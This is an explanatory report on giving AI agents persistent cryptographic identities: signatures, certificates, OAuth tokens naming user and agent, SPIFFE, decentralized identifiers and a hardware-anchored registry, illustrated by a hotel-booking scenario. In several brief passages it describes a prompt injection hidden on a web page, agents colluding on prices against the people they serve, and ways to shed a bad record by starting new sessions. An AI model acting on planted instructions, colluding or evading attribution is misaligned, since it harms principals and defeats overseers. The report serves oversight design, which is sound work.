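# Whether persistent cryptographic identity for AI agents strengthens or weakens oversight

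## What does it mean to give an AI agent a persistent cryptographic identity?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools or services with limited human supervision. It might send email, run code or spend money. Giving an agent a persistent cryptographic identity means giving it a name that stays the same over time and across its running copies, tools or physical bodies, plus a secret key it can use to prove that the name is its own. Companies, standards bodies and academic researchers have proposed such schemes.

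Few AI agents have a persistent cryptographic identity yet. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, says an agent's identity is often just a client ID, a string that shows little more than which software is making a request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys (roughly, passwords for software). According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity framework now in force covers AI agents.

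Advocates argue that people cannot oversee an agent they cannot identify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that when an agent causes harm, investigators need to work out which system was responsible and on whose authority it acted, though they also think it is too early to say whether identity schemes will work at scale. Critics worry that a persistent identity is useful to everyone who encounters it, including a thief who steals the key and other agents that gain something by recognising an old partner.

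### Forty hotel rooms

Suppose Ana asks a travel company's agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon. The company starts three instances of the agent, each a running copy with its own context and history. One looks for flights, one handles hotels and one watches for delays. The hotel instance calls another company's price-comparison agent, which calls a payment agent. A hotel later finds forty non-refundable rooms booked in Ana's name. Ana is the principal, the person the agents act for. The sequence of grants of authority from her to the payment agent is a delegation chain.

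The hotel knows very little about who did this. It received a web request with an API token that matched an account. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses hotel booking to illustrate that such tokens usually identify a user or a device and cannot be used to recognise the same party at a different service. The request may also have included the agent's name as plain text, but an attacker can type the same text. So the hotel cannot tell which of the three instances sent the request, or whether the same agent booked and abandoned forty rooms at another hotel last week. If Ana gave the agent her password, the hotel may not even know that it dealt with software. *Back to the Future*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this kind of credential sharing as common.

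Ana knows what she asked for and what the agent reported back. She has probably never heard of the payment agent.

An investigator who arrives a month later is in the worst position of the three, because the instance that made the booking has stopped running. Server logs remain, but they may not identify who was responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three ways an organisation can find the agent at fault but not the person answerable for it: several principals share one service account, the agent serves many people and nobody logged which task belonged to whom, or the organisation never linked its agents to owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a more serious scenario, in which an agent in a phone app spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up its user's home internet. Three months later, the FBI is investigating intrusions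 into a defence contractor's network. One log entry holds the name and build number of the agent that approved a routing, but the agent supplied that name itself, and nobody admits to having run it.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and issuers

Cryptography can fix that last weakness. The agent, or the company running it, generates two mathematically related numbers, a signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. The signing key produces digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check.

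RSA, a signature scheme, is simple enough to try by hand with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is n = 33, e = 3, and the signing key is d = 7. The agent first runs its message to a hotel ("one room, two nights") through a hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a short fingerprint, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Say the fingerprint is 5. The agent raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The hotel raises 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. It then computes the message's fingerprint, also gets 5, and accepts. If somebody had changed "one room" to "forty rooms" in transit, the fingerprints would not have matched and the check would have failed. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the signing key, so real RSA keys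 use an n of more than 600 digits. Real systems also have the hotel send a fresh random number for the agent to sign with its request, since otherwise an eavesdropper could record a valid message and send it again.

The hotel now knows that whoever sent the request could use the signing key that matches a certain public key. It doesn't yet know whose public key that is. Certificates fill this gap:

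1. The travel company sends its agent's public key, and the name it wants for the agent, to an issuer, a body that vouches for identities. For websites the issuer is called a certificate authority.
2. The issuer checks that the company has a right to the name. It then writes a short document with the name, the public key and an expiry date, and signs it with the issuer's own key. This document is the certificate.
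3. The agent sends the certificate along with its signed request.
4. The hotel already holds the issuer's public key. It checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, then the agent's signature on the request.
5. The hotel checks that the certificate has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it, which means declaring it invalid ahead of time.

Much now depends on the issuer, on how carefully it did step 2, and on the key staying in one place. The definition of a certificate in NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines includes the named party having "sole control of and access to the private key". That assumption is fair for a person with a smart card but strange for an agent whose three instances all load the same key file at startup. As Otsuka and colleagues note, anyone with access can duplicate a software image or an API key indefinitely, and no cryptographic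 test can tell the copies apart.

### Identification, authentication, authorization

Security engineers distinguish between identification, authentication and authorization, which everyday talk about "identity" runs together. Identification establishes which agent this claims to be, using an identifier (a string that refers to one agent, instance or principal). Authentication checks that claim, typically through a signature made with the right key. Authorization determines what the agent may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists separate questions for industry under each of these headings. In Ana's case, the hotel could authenticate the agent correctly and still not know whether she allowed it to book forty rooms. It could also skip identification and accept a prepaid voucher from any agent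 that presents one.

Some of the benefits people expect from agent identity come from authorization, which need not last longer than the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a setup in which the running software gets an identity document valid for minutes. The software also holds a separate token that specifies the human principal, the task, the permitted tools and network destinations, a budget and an expiry time. A budget of €600 in that token would have prevented Ana's problem whether or not the agent kept the same name from month to month. Anyone arguing for persistence has to show what a lasting identity adds to this.

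### Four things the name could refer to

The term "the agent" in Ana's story is ambiguous. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people might mean by "a non-human identity", and argue that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem.

| The identity refers to | In Ana's case | Typical evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained weights, which many other products also use | A hash of the weights | Until the developer retrains |
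| The configured agent | The travel company's system prompt, persona and tool permissions | A published description of the agent, or a hash of its prompt | A session or task |
| The running workload | The one process that wrote to the hotel | A short-lived certificate for that process | As long as the process runs |
| Delegated authority | Ana's permission to book a trip | An access token that names her and the agent | As long as the grant |

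Which row someone needs depends on what they are trying to find out or do. The model's developer wants to know whether every product built on the same weights is liable to do this. The travel company wants to know whether someone altered the system prompt. An engineer trying to stop the bookings needs to identify the exact process, and a hash of the weights can't do that because thousands of processes share it. A court will want Ana's grant.

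The last row differs in kind from the others, as Otsuka and colleagues say, because a model, a configured agent or a workload can each carry a grant from a principal. They also find most of the security problems in the second row, where the prompt, tools and credentials can all change while the underlying model stays the same. It is awkward, then, that the second row is what most people mean by "agent", and that it lasts a session or a task. *InterSAGE* (2026), one of many proposals, responds by binding developer, code, operator and context of use in a single signed card.

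Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to a human principal. Thick identity picks out a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, which a court could fine and expect to behave differently afterwards. They want thick identity because principals often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do, much as an employer can't foresee every crime of an employee, so penalties on principals alone will leave a lot of harm undeterred. They may be right, but a key can't supply thick identity, because it stays the same when the goals of the software using it change, and two instances with conflicting goals can share one. Arbel and colleagues' own proposal pairs a certificate with a company-like legal entity that owns assets and so has something to lose.

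### What a signature proves

A signature proves that something with access to the private key signed that exact message. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls an action signed with an agent's private key "an incorruptible proof", which is roughly accurate as a claim that the key was used but much too strong as a claim about anything else.

Suppose a rival of the Lisbon hotel hides a line of text on a web page, telling any visiting agent to book forty of the rival's non-refundable rooms. This is prompt injection, an attack in which planted text hijacks an agent's instructions. The agent reads the page, treats the line as part of its task and signs forty requests. Its key, its certificate and Ana's token are all valid. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering, and argue that current mechanisms authenticate the container without examining the content. Attestation, which is signed evidence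 about what software or hardware is running, made by something other than that software, doesn't solve the problem. Secure hardware would correctly confirm that the travel company's code is running unmodified, even though the agent is following the rival's instructions.

An agent's signature narrows the suspects to those who held the key or could influence something that held it, which is real progress for an investigator starting from an anonymous token. Like a human signature, it doesn't prove intent. Commerce has managed with human signatures despite this limit, but a bank that doubts one can call the customer to check, and a customer can't act in several places at once, as an agent can.

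### Three meanings of "persistent"

The word covers a lasting name, a lasting key and a lasting record of conduct, and a scheme can have one without the others.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) calls for an agent to stay recognisable and accountable when its network address, running software or session changes. This requires the agent's name to last, but its key can change. A website keeps its domain name for decades while its owner repeatedly replaces the certificate, and an agent could keep one name while its host issues it new keys every few minutes. In its ordinary sense, "persistent identity" requires only an identifier that stays the same and that its holder can prove at any given moment.

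*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) more ambitiously seeks to ground an agent's individuality in a stable, hard-to-forge key, so that its actions, funds and history attach to one enduring entity rather than to whoever controls the server. This stops a company from quietly substituting another agent under the same name, but it also makes the key very hard to replace. A thief who copies the key has an equal claim to be the agent, and switching to a new key means abandoning the agent's history unless a registry records the handover.

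A persistent identity can also connect an agent to a record of its past actions. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which a regulator can use to look up that aircraft's incidents and repairs. The number is only useful if somebody writes down the incidents, keeps the file after the instance is gone and lets the right people read it. A record also depends on linking, which means establishing that two actions took place under the same identity. A designer can restrict linking by using what NIST calls pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, meaningless strings that are different for each service. The hotel could then recognise Ana's agent on its next visit, but the hotel and the airline could not match their files by comparing identifiers.

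Standards bodies haven't decided which of these they want. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

### Seeing, attributing, limiting, stopping

Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, attribute it, limit it and stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a companion report on managing agents. Four of that report's ten principles match these abilities fairly well: auditability, traceable identity, least privilege (no wider permissions than the task needs) and interruptibility. Under traceable identity, the report calls for unique identifiers and for credentials that are narrow, time-limited and non-transferable. A credential here is any data that a holder presents to prove an identity or a permission, such as a certificate or a token.

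Of the four abilities, identity helps most with attribution. It helps with seeing by making log entries easier to sort, but somebody still has to keep the logs and read them. It helps with limiting by giving the hotel or the travel company something to attach permissions to. People are most likely to expect too much of it when it comes to stopping. If the issuer revokes the agent's certificate, the hotel will refuse the forty-first booking, but the three instances will keep running and can act anywhere that doesn't check certificates. Halting them takes a switch in the infrastructure that the agent can't reach, which the companion report recommends under interruptibility. Identity helps more modestly here, by giving the hotel somebody to call.

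### Four effects that could go either way

Advocates of persistent identity have their strongest case on tracing. If the agent signs every booking under an identifier with a named owner, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, the investigator can trace the forty rooms to a person even after the instance is gone. Tracing is less certain in the cases that matter most. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed protocol that can prove which human authorised a particular action three or four steps down a delegation chain. Someone with a crime to hide will also prefer an agent with no identity, or with Ana's. If the agent has Ana's identity, its valid signature will lead the investigator to the wrong person.

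The argument for separate identities is that they limit access better than current practice does. When ten agents share one API key, nobody can narrow or withdraw access for just one of them. With separate identities, the travel company can give the hotel instance permission only to book hotels, and revoke it without affecting the other agents. The opposing argument is that persistent identities accumulate permissions. If many services trust an identity, whoever steals its key gains access to all of them. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* seems to address this risk, since it tells developers to scope permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity".

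Requiring signatures prevents the simplest kind of impersonation. Anyone can copy a name, but forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so a hotel that insists on signatures shuts out everyone who merely claims to be Ana's agent. It doesn't shut out attackers who steal the agent's key or plant instructions for the agent to follow, and signatures may even help them. A hotel that used to phone to confirm a forty-room booking may stop doing so once the request arrives with a valid certificate.

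Finally, persistent identity affects how agents treat one another. A lasting record gives an agent, or at least its owner, a reputation to protect. If new identities are hard to obtain, it also hampers Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, for instance to flood a ratings system. But agents that want to collude against the people they serve need to recognise past partners, just as honest traders do. Suppose the pricing agents of ten Lisbon hotels meet every day under fixed, provable names. Each can learn which of the others keep prices high and punish any that undercut. Using new pseudonyms every day would make this much harder, but it would also make it much harder for a regulator to identify which agents had colluded.

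## How would the proposed agent identity systems work?

Most proposals for agent identity reuse technology that already secures websites and company networks. They differ in what they attach a name to, how long the name lasts, and who can issue, read and cancel it. Several of the proposed systems have not been built.

### An ID for each instance

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving every instance of an AI system its own ID, made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, so Ana's hotel instance might be "travelbot-4.2:8c1f07". The system part changes if the company swaps the underlying model. Attributes are any facts that could help somebody decide how to deal with the instance. The paper tentatively suggests starting with a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of the system's past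 incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

The deployer, the company running the system, would issue the ID and send it with every request. The hotel, Ana and any agent that dealt with the instance would see it. Auditors and regulators could get it later from records. Some attributes might be visible only to some readers. For example, only government authorities might see the user's legal name.

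Before the hotel can rely on such an ID, the system has to guard against several kinds of fraud. An attacker might alter the ID in transit, or invent one and attribute it to the travel company. Encrypting the connection, as browsers do, prevents alteration, and the issuer's signature exposes invented IDs. An attacker might also attach the travel company's genuine ID to a different agent, which is harder to prevent because anyone who receives an ID can copy it. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each of the instance's outputs, as the C2PA standard binds claims about a photograph's origin to the photograph. Even then, the attributes in the ID may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

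A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated functions that the earlier ID had combined. Identity binding links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. Certification provides checkable, revocable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The agent ID holds and presents both. Different parties can then issue and read each one. For example, a trusted intermediary could hold Ana's name and release it only for something like a legal claim, while the hotel learns just that a real person is responsible.

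Certification looks like the weakest of these. The 2025 paper cites evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because sites with something to hide had more reason to get a seal.

Neither paper proposes using IDs everywhere. The 2024 proposal recommends limited experiments in high-stakes settings such as large payments, where a service might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. The proposal also doesn't cover people who run agents on their own computers, since they have no deployer to issue IDs.

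### Short-lived certificates for running software

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives names to running programs, so that they can recognise one another without stored passwords. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents for their usefulness to agents, and rated only SPIFFE and the related standards work as production-ready. In the travel company's data centre it would work roughly like this:

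1. An engineer registers a rule: any process running a certain software package on certain machines may have the name "travel.example/hotel-agent".
2. When the hotel instance starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity. It doesn't present a password.
3. The helper asks the operating system what kind of process is asking. This is the attestation step.
4. If the answers match the rule, the company's issuer signs a certificate for that name and a newly generated public key. The certificate might last an hour.
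5. The helper keeps replacing the certificate until the process stops.

An agent can keep the same name for years, but each of its keys expires within a few hours. Someone who copies a key can use it for an hour. The company can cut off an agent by deleting the rule that assigns its name and waiting for its last certificate to expire. The engineer who writes the rules decides whether all copies of an agent share one name or each get their own.

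This works because the travel company controls the machines. The Lisbon hotel doesn't control them and can't see which process asked for the certificate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* identifies this as the main obstacle to using SPIFFE between organisations. If the hotel accepts certificates from the travel company's issuer, it is trusting the company to have run the attestation honestly. The certificate also doesn't record what Ana allowed.

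The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called WIMSE that is extending workload identity across different systems. The AIMS draft, an individual submission to that group, combines existing standards into an architecture for agents. The architecture uses credentials that carry two identities, and it covers agents from creation to retirement. The draft's security sections had not yet been written when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

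### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth is the standard behind web pages where you approve an app's access to your calendar. Once you approve, a program called an authorization server gives the app an access token, which the calendar service accepts in place of your password. An agent can use OAuth in the same way, but the calendar service may then record the agent's actions as yours.

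The OpenID Foundation's paper proposes that agents stop impersonating users and instead present tokens that identify both the user and the agent. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person who gave permission, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent using it. If Ana's agent books a room, the service can then record that the agent did so on Ana's authority. OAuth is already used across the web, but the OAuth flow that would make these tokens routine for agents is still a proposal.

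Suppose Ana has an account with the hotel group, and the group's authorization server already accepts certificates from the travel company's issuer. She asks for one room for two nights, at no more than €600.

1. The hotel instance starts and gets a one-hour certificate from the travel company's issuer.
2. The instance generates a random secret. It sends Ana's browser to the hotel group's server with a hash of the secret and a request for permission to book one room for up to €600.
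3. Ana logs in on the hotel group's own page, so the agent never sees her password. The page shows her which agent is asking and what for. She approves, and the server sends a one-time code back through her browser.
4. The instance sends the server the code, the original secret, its certificate and a signature made with the matching key. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 2, so a thief who intercepted only the code can't use it. It then checks the certificate and the signature to confirm which agent is asking.
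5. The server creates an access token, signs it with its own key and sends it to the instance.

| Field in the token | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The hotel group's authorization server | Shows which public key will verify the token |
| sub (subject) | Ana's account | Names the person whose authority this is |
| act (actor) | travelbot-4.2:8c1f07 | Names the agent |
| aud (audience) | The hotel group's booking service | Prevents use of the token elsewhere |
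| authorization details | One room, up to €600 | Sets the permission |
| cnf (confirmation) | A fingerprint of the instance's public key | Prevents use by anyone without that key |
| exp (expiry) | 14:12, ten minutes from now | Limits the damage from theft |

6. The instance sends its booking to the booking service with the token and a small, freshly signed proof. The proof covers the service's web address, the time and a hash of the token. This technique, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), is one that NIST recommends against token theft.
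7. The booking service checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the audience. It checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the booking is within the permission. It then books the room and logs both names.

Nobody in this sequence has signed the booking itself. The server signed the permission, and the instance signed a proof that it was the one using that permission, but DPoP doesn't cover the body of the request. If Ana later disputes the dates, the hotel has only its own log to show her. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to fill this gap with signed documents called mandates. Ana signs an Intent Mandate with her instructions and later a Cart Mandate for the specific purchase. If she has authorised a task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets her conditions exactly. The agent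 could then make purchases she didn't intend if her conditions are too loose. For example, "rooms in Lisbon under €600 each" would allow it to book forty rooms.

Spending limits have a similar weakness. A token is a fixed piece of text, so somebody has to keep count of what the agent has spent. If the booking service applies the €600 limit to each request separately, the agent can make forty bookings before 14:12. The hotel group can prevent this by keeping a running total for each token, but it can't see what the agent spends at a rival chain. The OpenID Foundation's paper suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses. This is a good idea for agents that act within seconds, but it requires the same bookkeeping.

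Almost nothing in this purchase has to persist. The booking would go through even if the name in the "act" field were new to the hotel and never used there again.

### What happens when a second agent joins

The hotel instance now needs help from another company's price-comparison agent, which has to search the hotel group's private rates. If the hotel instance forwarded its own token, the booking service would refuse it, because the comparison agent can't sign with the hotel instance's key. But many systems still use plain bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In those systems, the request would succeed and the log would wrongly show that the hotel instance made it.

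OAuth's token exchange is a better method. The hotel instance presents its token to the authorization server and requests a new token with fewer permissions for the comparison agent. Ana is still the subject of the new token. The comparison agent is the actor, and the hotel instance appears inside the "act" field as the previous actor.

Engineers call this narrowing of permissions scope attenuation. If P₀ is the set of things Ana allowed and Pₙ is what the nth agent in the chain may do, the rule is

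P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

so that each agent has at most the permissions of the one before. Say Ana allows searching, booking, and paying up to €600. The hotel instance gets all of these and the comparison agent gets only searching. If a malicious web page hijacks the comparison agent, the attacker can look at hotel prices.

Narrowing would make the payment fail in Ana's original chain, where the comparison agent called the payment agent, because an agent that may only search can't pass on permission to pay. The travel company could redesign the chain so that the hotel instance calls the payment agent itself. Giving the comparison agent a payment permission just to pass on would be less work, but it would undo much of the benefit of narrowing.

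Token exchange also means contacting the server at every step. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits avoid the delay by letting an agent narrow a token by itself. In a Macaroon, the server has a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier n and a tag

t₀ = H(K, n)

where H is a hash function that takes a key. To add the restriction c₁, "search only", the hotel instance computes

t₁ = H(t₀, c₁)

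and passes on n, c₁ and t₁, but keeps t₀ to itself. The comparison agent can add another restriction in the same way, using t₁ as the key. It can't remove "search only", because for that it would need t₀, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from t₁ to t₀. The server knows K, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check the final tag.

The drawback is that nobody has a list of the tokens further down the chain. If Ana withdraws her permission, a service that checks tokens offline has no immediate way to find out. The OpenID Foundation's paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" in such systems. It suggests that the Shared Signals Framework could help. This standard lets one organisation warn others about a cancelled account within moments, but every service in the chain would have to subscribe.

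Even with token exchange, the chain breaks in more than one place at the boundary between companies. The hotel group's server may have no record of the comparison company, so it can't check who will receive the new token. Some systems solve this by letting any software register itself on the spot. The OpenID Foundation objects in its paper that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a real developer, so the "act" field would hold a name that couldn't be traced to anyone.

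The payment is a harder case, because Ana's bank has its own authorization server and won't accept the hotel group's tokens. At best, the bank's server reads the hotel group's token and issues a new one that repeats the history of who asked whom. Only the bank's server signs the new token, so the bank's payment system has nothing signed by the comparison agent or the hotel instance. If a server along the way recorded the history wrongly, nobody further down can tell. Under the token-exchange standard, earlier actors are also listed just for information, and services shouldn't consider them when deciding whether to allow a request. So the history may help an investigator afterwards, but a bank that follows the standard won't refuse a payment because of a suspicious agent two steps back.

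Any agent can also bypass the identity system by opening an ordinary browser and logging in with a person's password. New standards may fix some of the other gaps. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying a request's context through a chain of calls and narrowing it along the way.

### Identifiers that need no central issuer

Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are a World Wide Web Consortium standard for names that people or programs can create themselves. The agent's controller generates a key pair and a name such as "did:example:7f3a", then publishes a document that lists the public key, often on a blockchain. Anyone can look up the name to find the key. The controller changes keys by signing an update with the old key.

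Facts about the agent come separately from its identifier, as verifiable credentials. The travel company might sign a statement that did:example:7f3a may book travel for Ana. When the agent contacts the hotel, the hotel sends it a random number, and the agent signs the number together with the credential. The hotel then checks the company's signature and the agent's, as it would with a certificate. Neither the agent nor the hotel needs an account with the other beforehand, which is the main attraction for agents that deal with unfamiliar services.

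An issuer can revoke the credentials it signed but not the identifier, which belongs to whoever has the key. Someone who steals the key can therefore take over the identifier by signing an update that replaces the owner's key with their own. New identifiers are also easy to make, so a DID alone doesn't prevent a Sybil attack. A hotel that wants protection has to require a credential from an issuer that limits how many it gives out, which brings back much of the central control that DIDs were supposed to remove.

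*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the fact that a credential stays the same while an agent's condition changes. Before cooperating with another agent, an agent sends it a challenge asking for evidence of its current state, such as its context and workload. A prototype on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, had delays of seconds and fees below one US dollar. Those figures would suit an agent that keeps its identity for months, but they suit disposable instances much less well. If each registration cost ten cents, a platform that registered 100,000 instances a day would pay $10,000 daily.

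The security analysis also assumes that the controller and the issuer set up the agent's identity correctly. That assumption is reasonable if the threat is an outsider impersonating an honest company's agent. But an overseer also has to worry about a dishonest company, and the analysis offers no assurance against that threat.

The best-known industry project of this kind is KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the identity company Vouched donated the specification in March 2026, and early demonstrations have shown agents completing purchases for consumers. KYA-OS records each delegation as a signed credential with an explicit scope. The lowest of its three conformance levels accepts existing identifiers and OAuth-style tokens. Support for revocation and full DID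 checking begins at the middle level, so a hotel told that an agent "supports KYA-OS" should ask which level.

### Signed agent cards

In Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, each agent has a card, a file listing its name, web address and skills. Other agents read the card before deciding whether to work with that agent. The agent's provider can sign the card so that readers can detect changes. The card lasts until the provider replaces it. A2A leaves permissions to other protocols.

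A signature shows that the card is unaltered, but the provider could have exaggerated the agent's skills. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could get most of the tasks through how it advertises itself, without failing any identity check. If the comparison agent chooses a payment agent by reading cards, it may choose the one with the most impressive list of skills, and that card's signature will still be valid.

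### A permanent registry tied to hardware

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes the most persistent identity of these systems. It describes a worldwide registry of "autonomous entities", from cloud agents to delivery robots, whose names would survive software updates, repairs and changes of job. The registry would be organised like the internet's domain name system. A governance authority would set policy, registry operators would keep the master databases, and competing registrars would deal with the agents.

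Where possible, the registry anchors each identity to a security chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many computers or the chip in a smart card such as a YubiKey. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, which is designed to keep anyone from extracting the key, and signs a certificate for the key. An agent enrols by proving to a registrar that it can use such a chip. The registrar sends a hash of the chip's public key to the registry operator, which checks that no other identity is using the same chip. The agent then gets a permanent name, and the registrar issues it standard login tokens that services can check with their existing software.

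The chip is meant to make identities expensive. Creating a thousand of them requires a thousand devices, which Drake says would make large-scale fraud "economically infeasible", but that depends on how much the fraud would bring in. If a device costs $50, a thousand identities cost $50,000, which is too much for most spammers but not for a criminal group that expects to steal millions. The draft also accepts virtual TPMs, which cloud providers create in software, and the cost of a physical chip is a poor guide to what those identities would cost. Agents with no hardware can still join, at a lower level of trust.

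Under Drake's rules, nobody can revoke an identity. Registrars can disable a stolen device, services can stop trusting a registrar, and an agent can lose its human-readable nickname, but the permanent name and its history remain. Drake compares the registry to a birth certificate office and leaves reputation scores and punishment to others. The permanent record would help investigators because a guilty party couldn't erase it, but it would be less useful for stopping an agent, since each service would have to decide separately to refuse the name.

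A larger problem for oversight is that the draft allows for human operators but doesn't require them. An agent could keep an identity for decades without any person linked to it, and the hotel couldn't work out whom to sue even from a perfect record of the agent's bookings. To fix this, the registry would need something like the identity binding in Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper. The chip also identifies only the device, not the software on it, so the travel company could replace the agent entirely and keep the name.

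*Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), another IETF draft from the month before, takes nearly the opposite view. It aims to make every agent's actions traceable to a responsible human while avoiding global identifiers and anything else that would let observers track an agent across contexts. It defines principles but no protocol, so nobody can yet test whether both aims can be achieved together.

### What is running and what is still a draft

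Companies can already buy identity systems for agents. The OpenID Foundation's paper lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among the systems that vendors were rolling out in October 2025. These systems give each agent its own entry in the company's directory, much like an employee's, so that an administrator can approve, audit and remove the agent. HashiCorp has added SPIFFE support to Vault, its widely used store for passwords and keys. These products work best inside one company. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors' systems used incompatible credentials and defined delegation differently.

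Far fewer products are available for identifying agents between companies. One candidate is Web Bot Auth, an IETF proposal backed by the web-security company Cloudflare, which lets an agent platform sign its requests to websites. The hotel could use it to confirm that a request came from the travel company's platform, but would need another source for Ana's name and permissions. The FIDO Alliance, whose standards allow people to log in without passwords, is working on credentials for consumers' agents, but NIST described that work in August 2026 as being in its early phases.

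Anyone can submit an IETF draft, so a draft can look more official than it is, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. Drake's was an individual, experimental submission with an expiry date of 24 November 2026. The only implementations it lists are Drake's own registrar and two services that accept its tokens.

The working groups are still debating basics. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, where participants discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it. The same meeting had an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan adds that a service can often check that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it, and may not need to identify the agent at all.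 Many of the designs don't address this possibility.

In the United States, NIST has drawn the most attention. It took comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues from February to April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August it published a blog post on what it had learned, and in October it published a second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The next step is a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to demonstrate agent identification, authentication and authorization. The concept paper promises a practice guide based on commercially available products, and companies could choose whether to follow it.

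Booth and colleagues limit the project's initial effort to agents inside enterprises. They leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which is how the hotel would see Ana's agent. In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

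| Design | What it binds | How long it lasts | Who issues it | Who can read it | Who can revoke it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | An instance to facts about it and its system | The life of the instance, though records may last longer | The deployer | Services, users and agents that deal with it; auditors through records | Services can block it; the deployer can stop the instance | Research proposal |
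| SPIFFE certificate | A running process to a name and a key | Often an hour; the name can last for years | The organisation that runs the machines | Any service the process connects to | The same organisation, by not renewing it | In production, mostly within organisations |
| Two-name OAuth token | A user, an agent and a permission | Minutes to hours | The service's authorization server | The service that receives it | The user or the server, sometimes only once the token expires | OAuth in production; the agent version is a proposal |
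| DID with verifiable credentials | A self-made name to a key, and signed claims to the name | The name indefinitely; credentials until expiry | The controller makes the name; other parties sign the credentials | Anyone can look up the name; the agent chooses who sees its credentials | The issuer can revoke credentials; only the key's holder controls the name | Web standard exists; agent versions are prototypes and early demonstrations |
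| Signed A2A card | A description of an agent to its provider's key | Until the provider replaces it | The provider | Any agent or service that can fetch the card | The provider, by withdrawing it | Available in the protocol |
| Hardware-anchored registry | A permanent name to one or more security chips | Forever | Registrars, under a governance authority | Services that receive its tokens or query the registry | Nobody; registrars can disable a device | Individual draft, expired in November 2026 |

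## When one agent runs as many copies, what should the identity attach to?

A passport works because its holder has one body. If border police detain a traveller in Lisbon, nobody needs to check whether the same person is also in Tangier. But the travel company can start another copy of its hotel agent in seconds, with the same weights, the same prompt and perhaps the same signing key.

How much one copy's misconduct should count against the others depends on the cause. A careless line in the system prompt affects every copy, while an instruction planted on a web page affects only the copies that read the page. Someone who sees one copy misbehave usually can't tell at first which kind of fault is responsible, so a useful identity has to allow for both.

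### Rules for copies, branches and composites

Chan and colleagues define an instance as one initial user plus one history of interaction, which is roughly a chat session. Instances don't affect each other unless they communicate or change something they share, such as a bank account. An incident in one session therefore needn't count against another. But people can save, split and combine sessions, and the 2024 proposal has a rule for each case.

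| What happens | Rule | How somebody could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | New instance identifier | Start a new session to leave a bad record behind |
| A user reloads a saved session | Keep the old identifier, or link the new one to it | Paste the old conversation into a new session |
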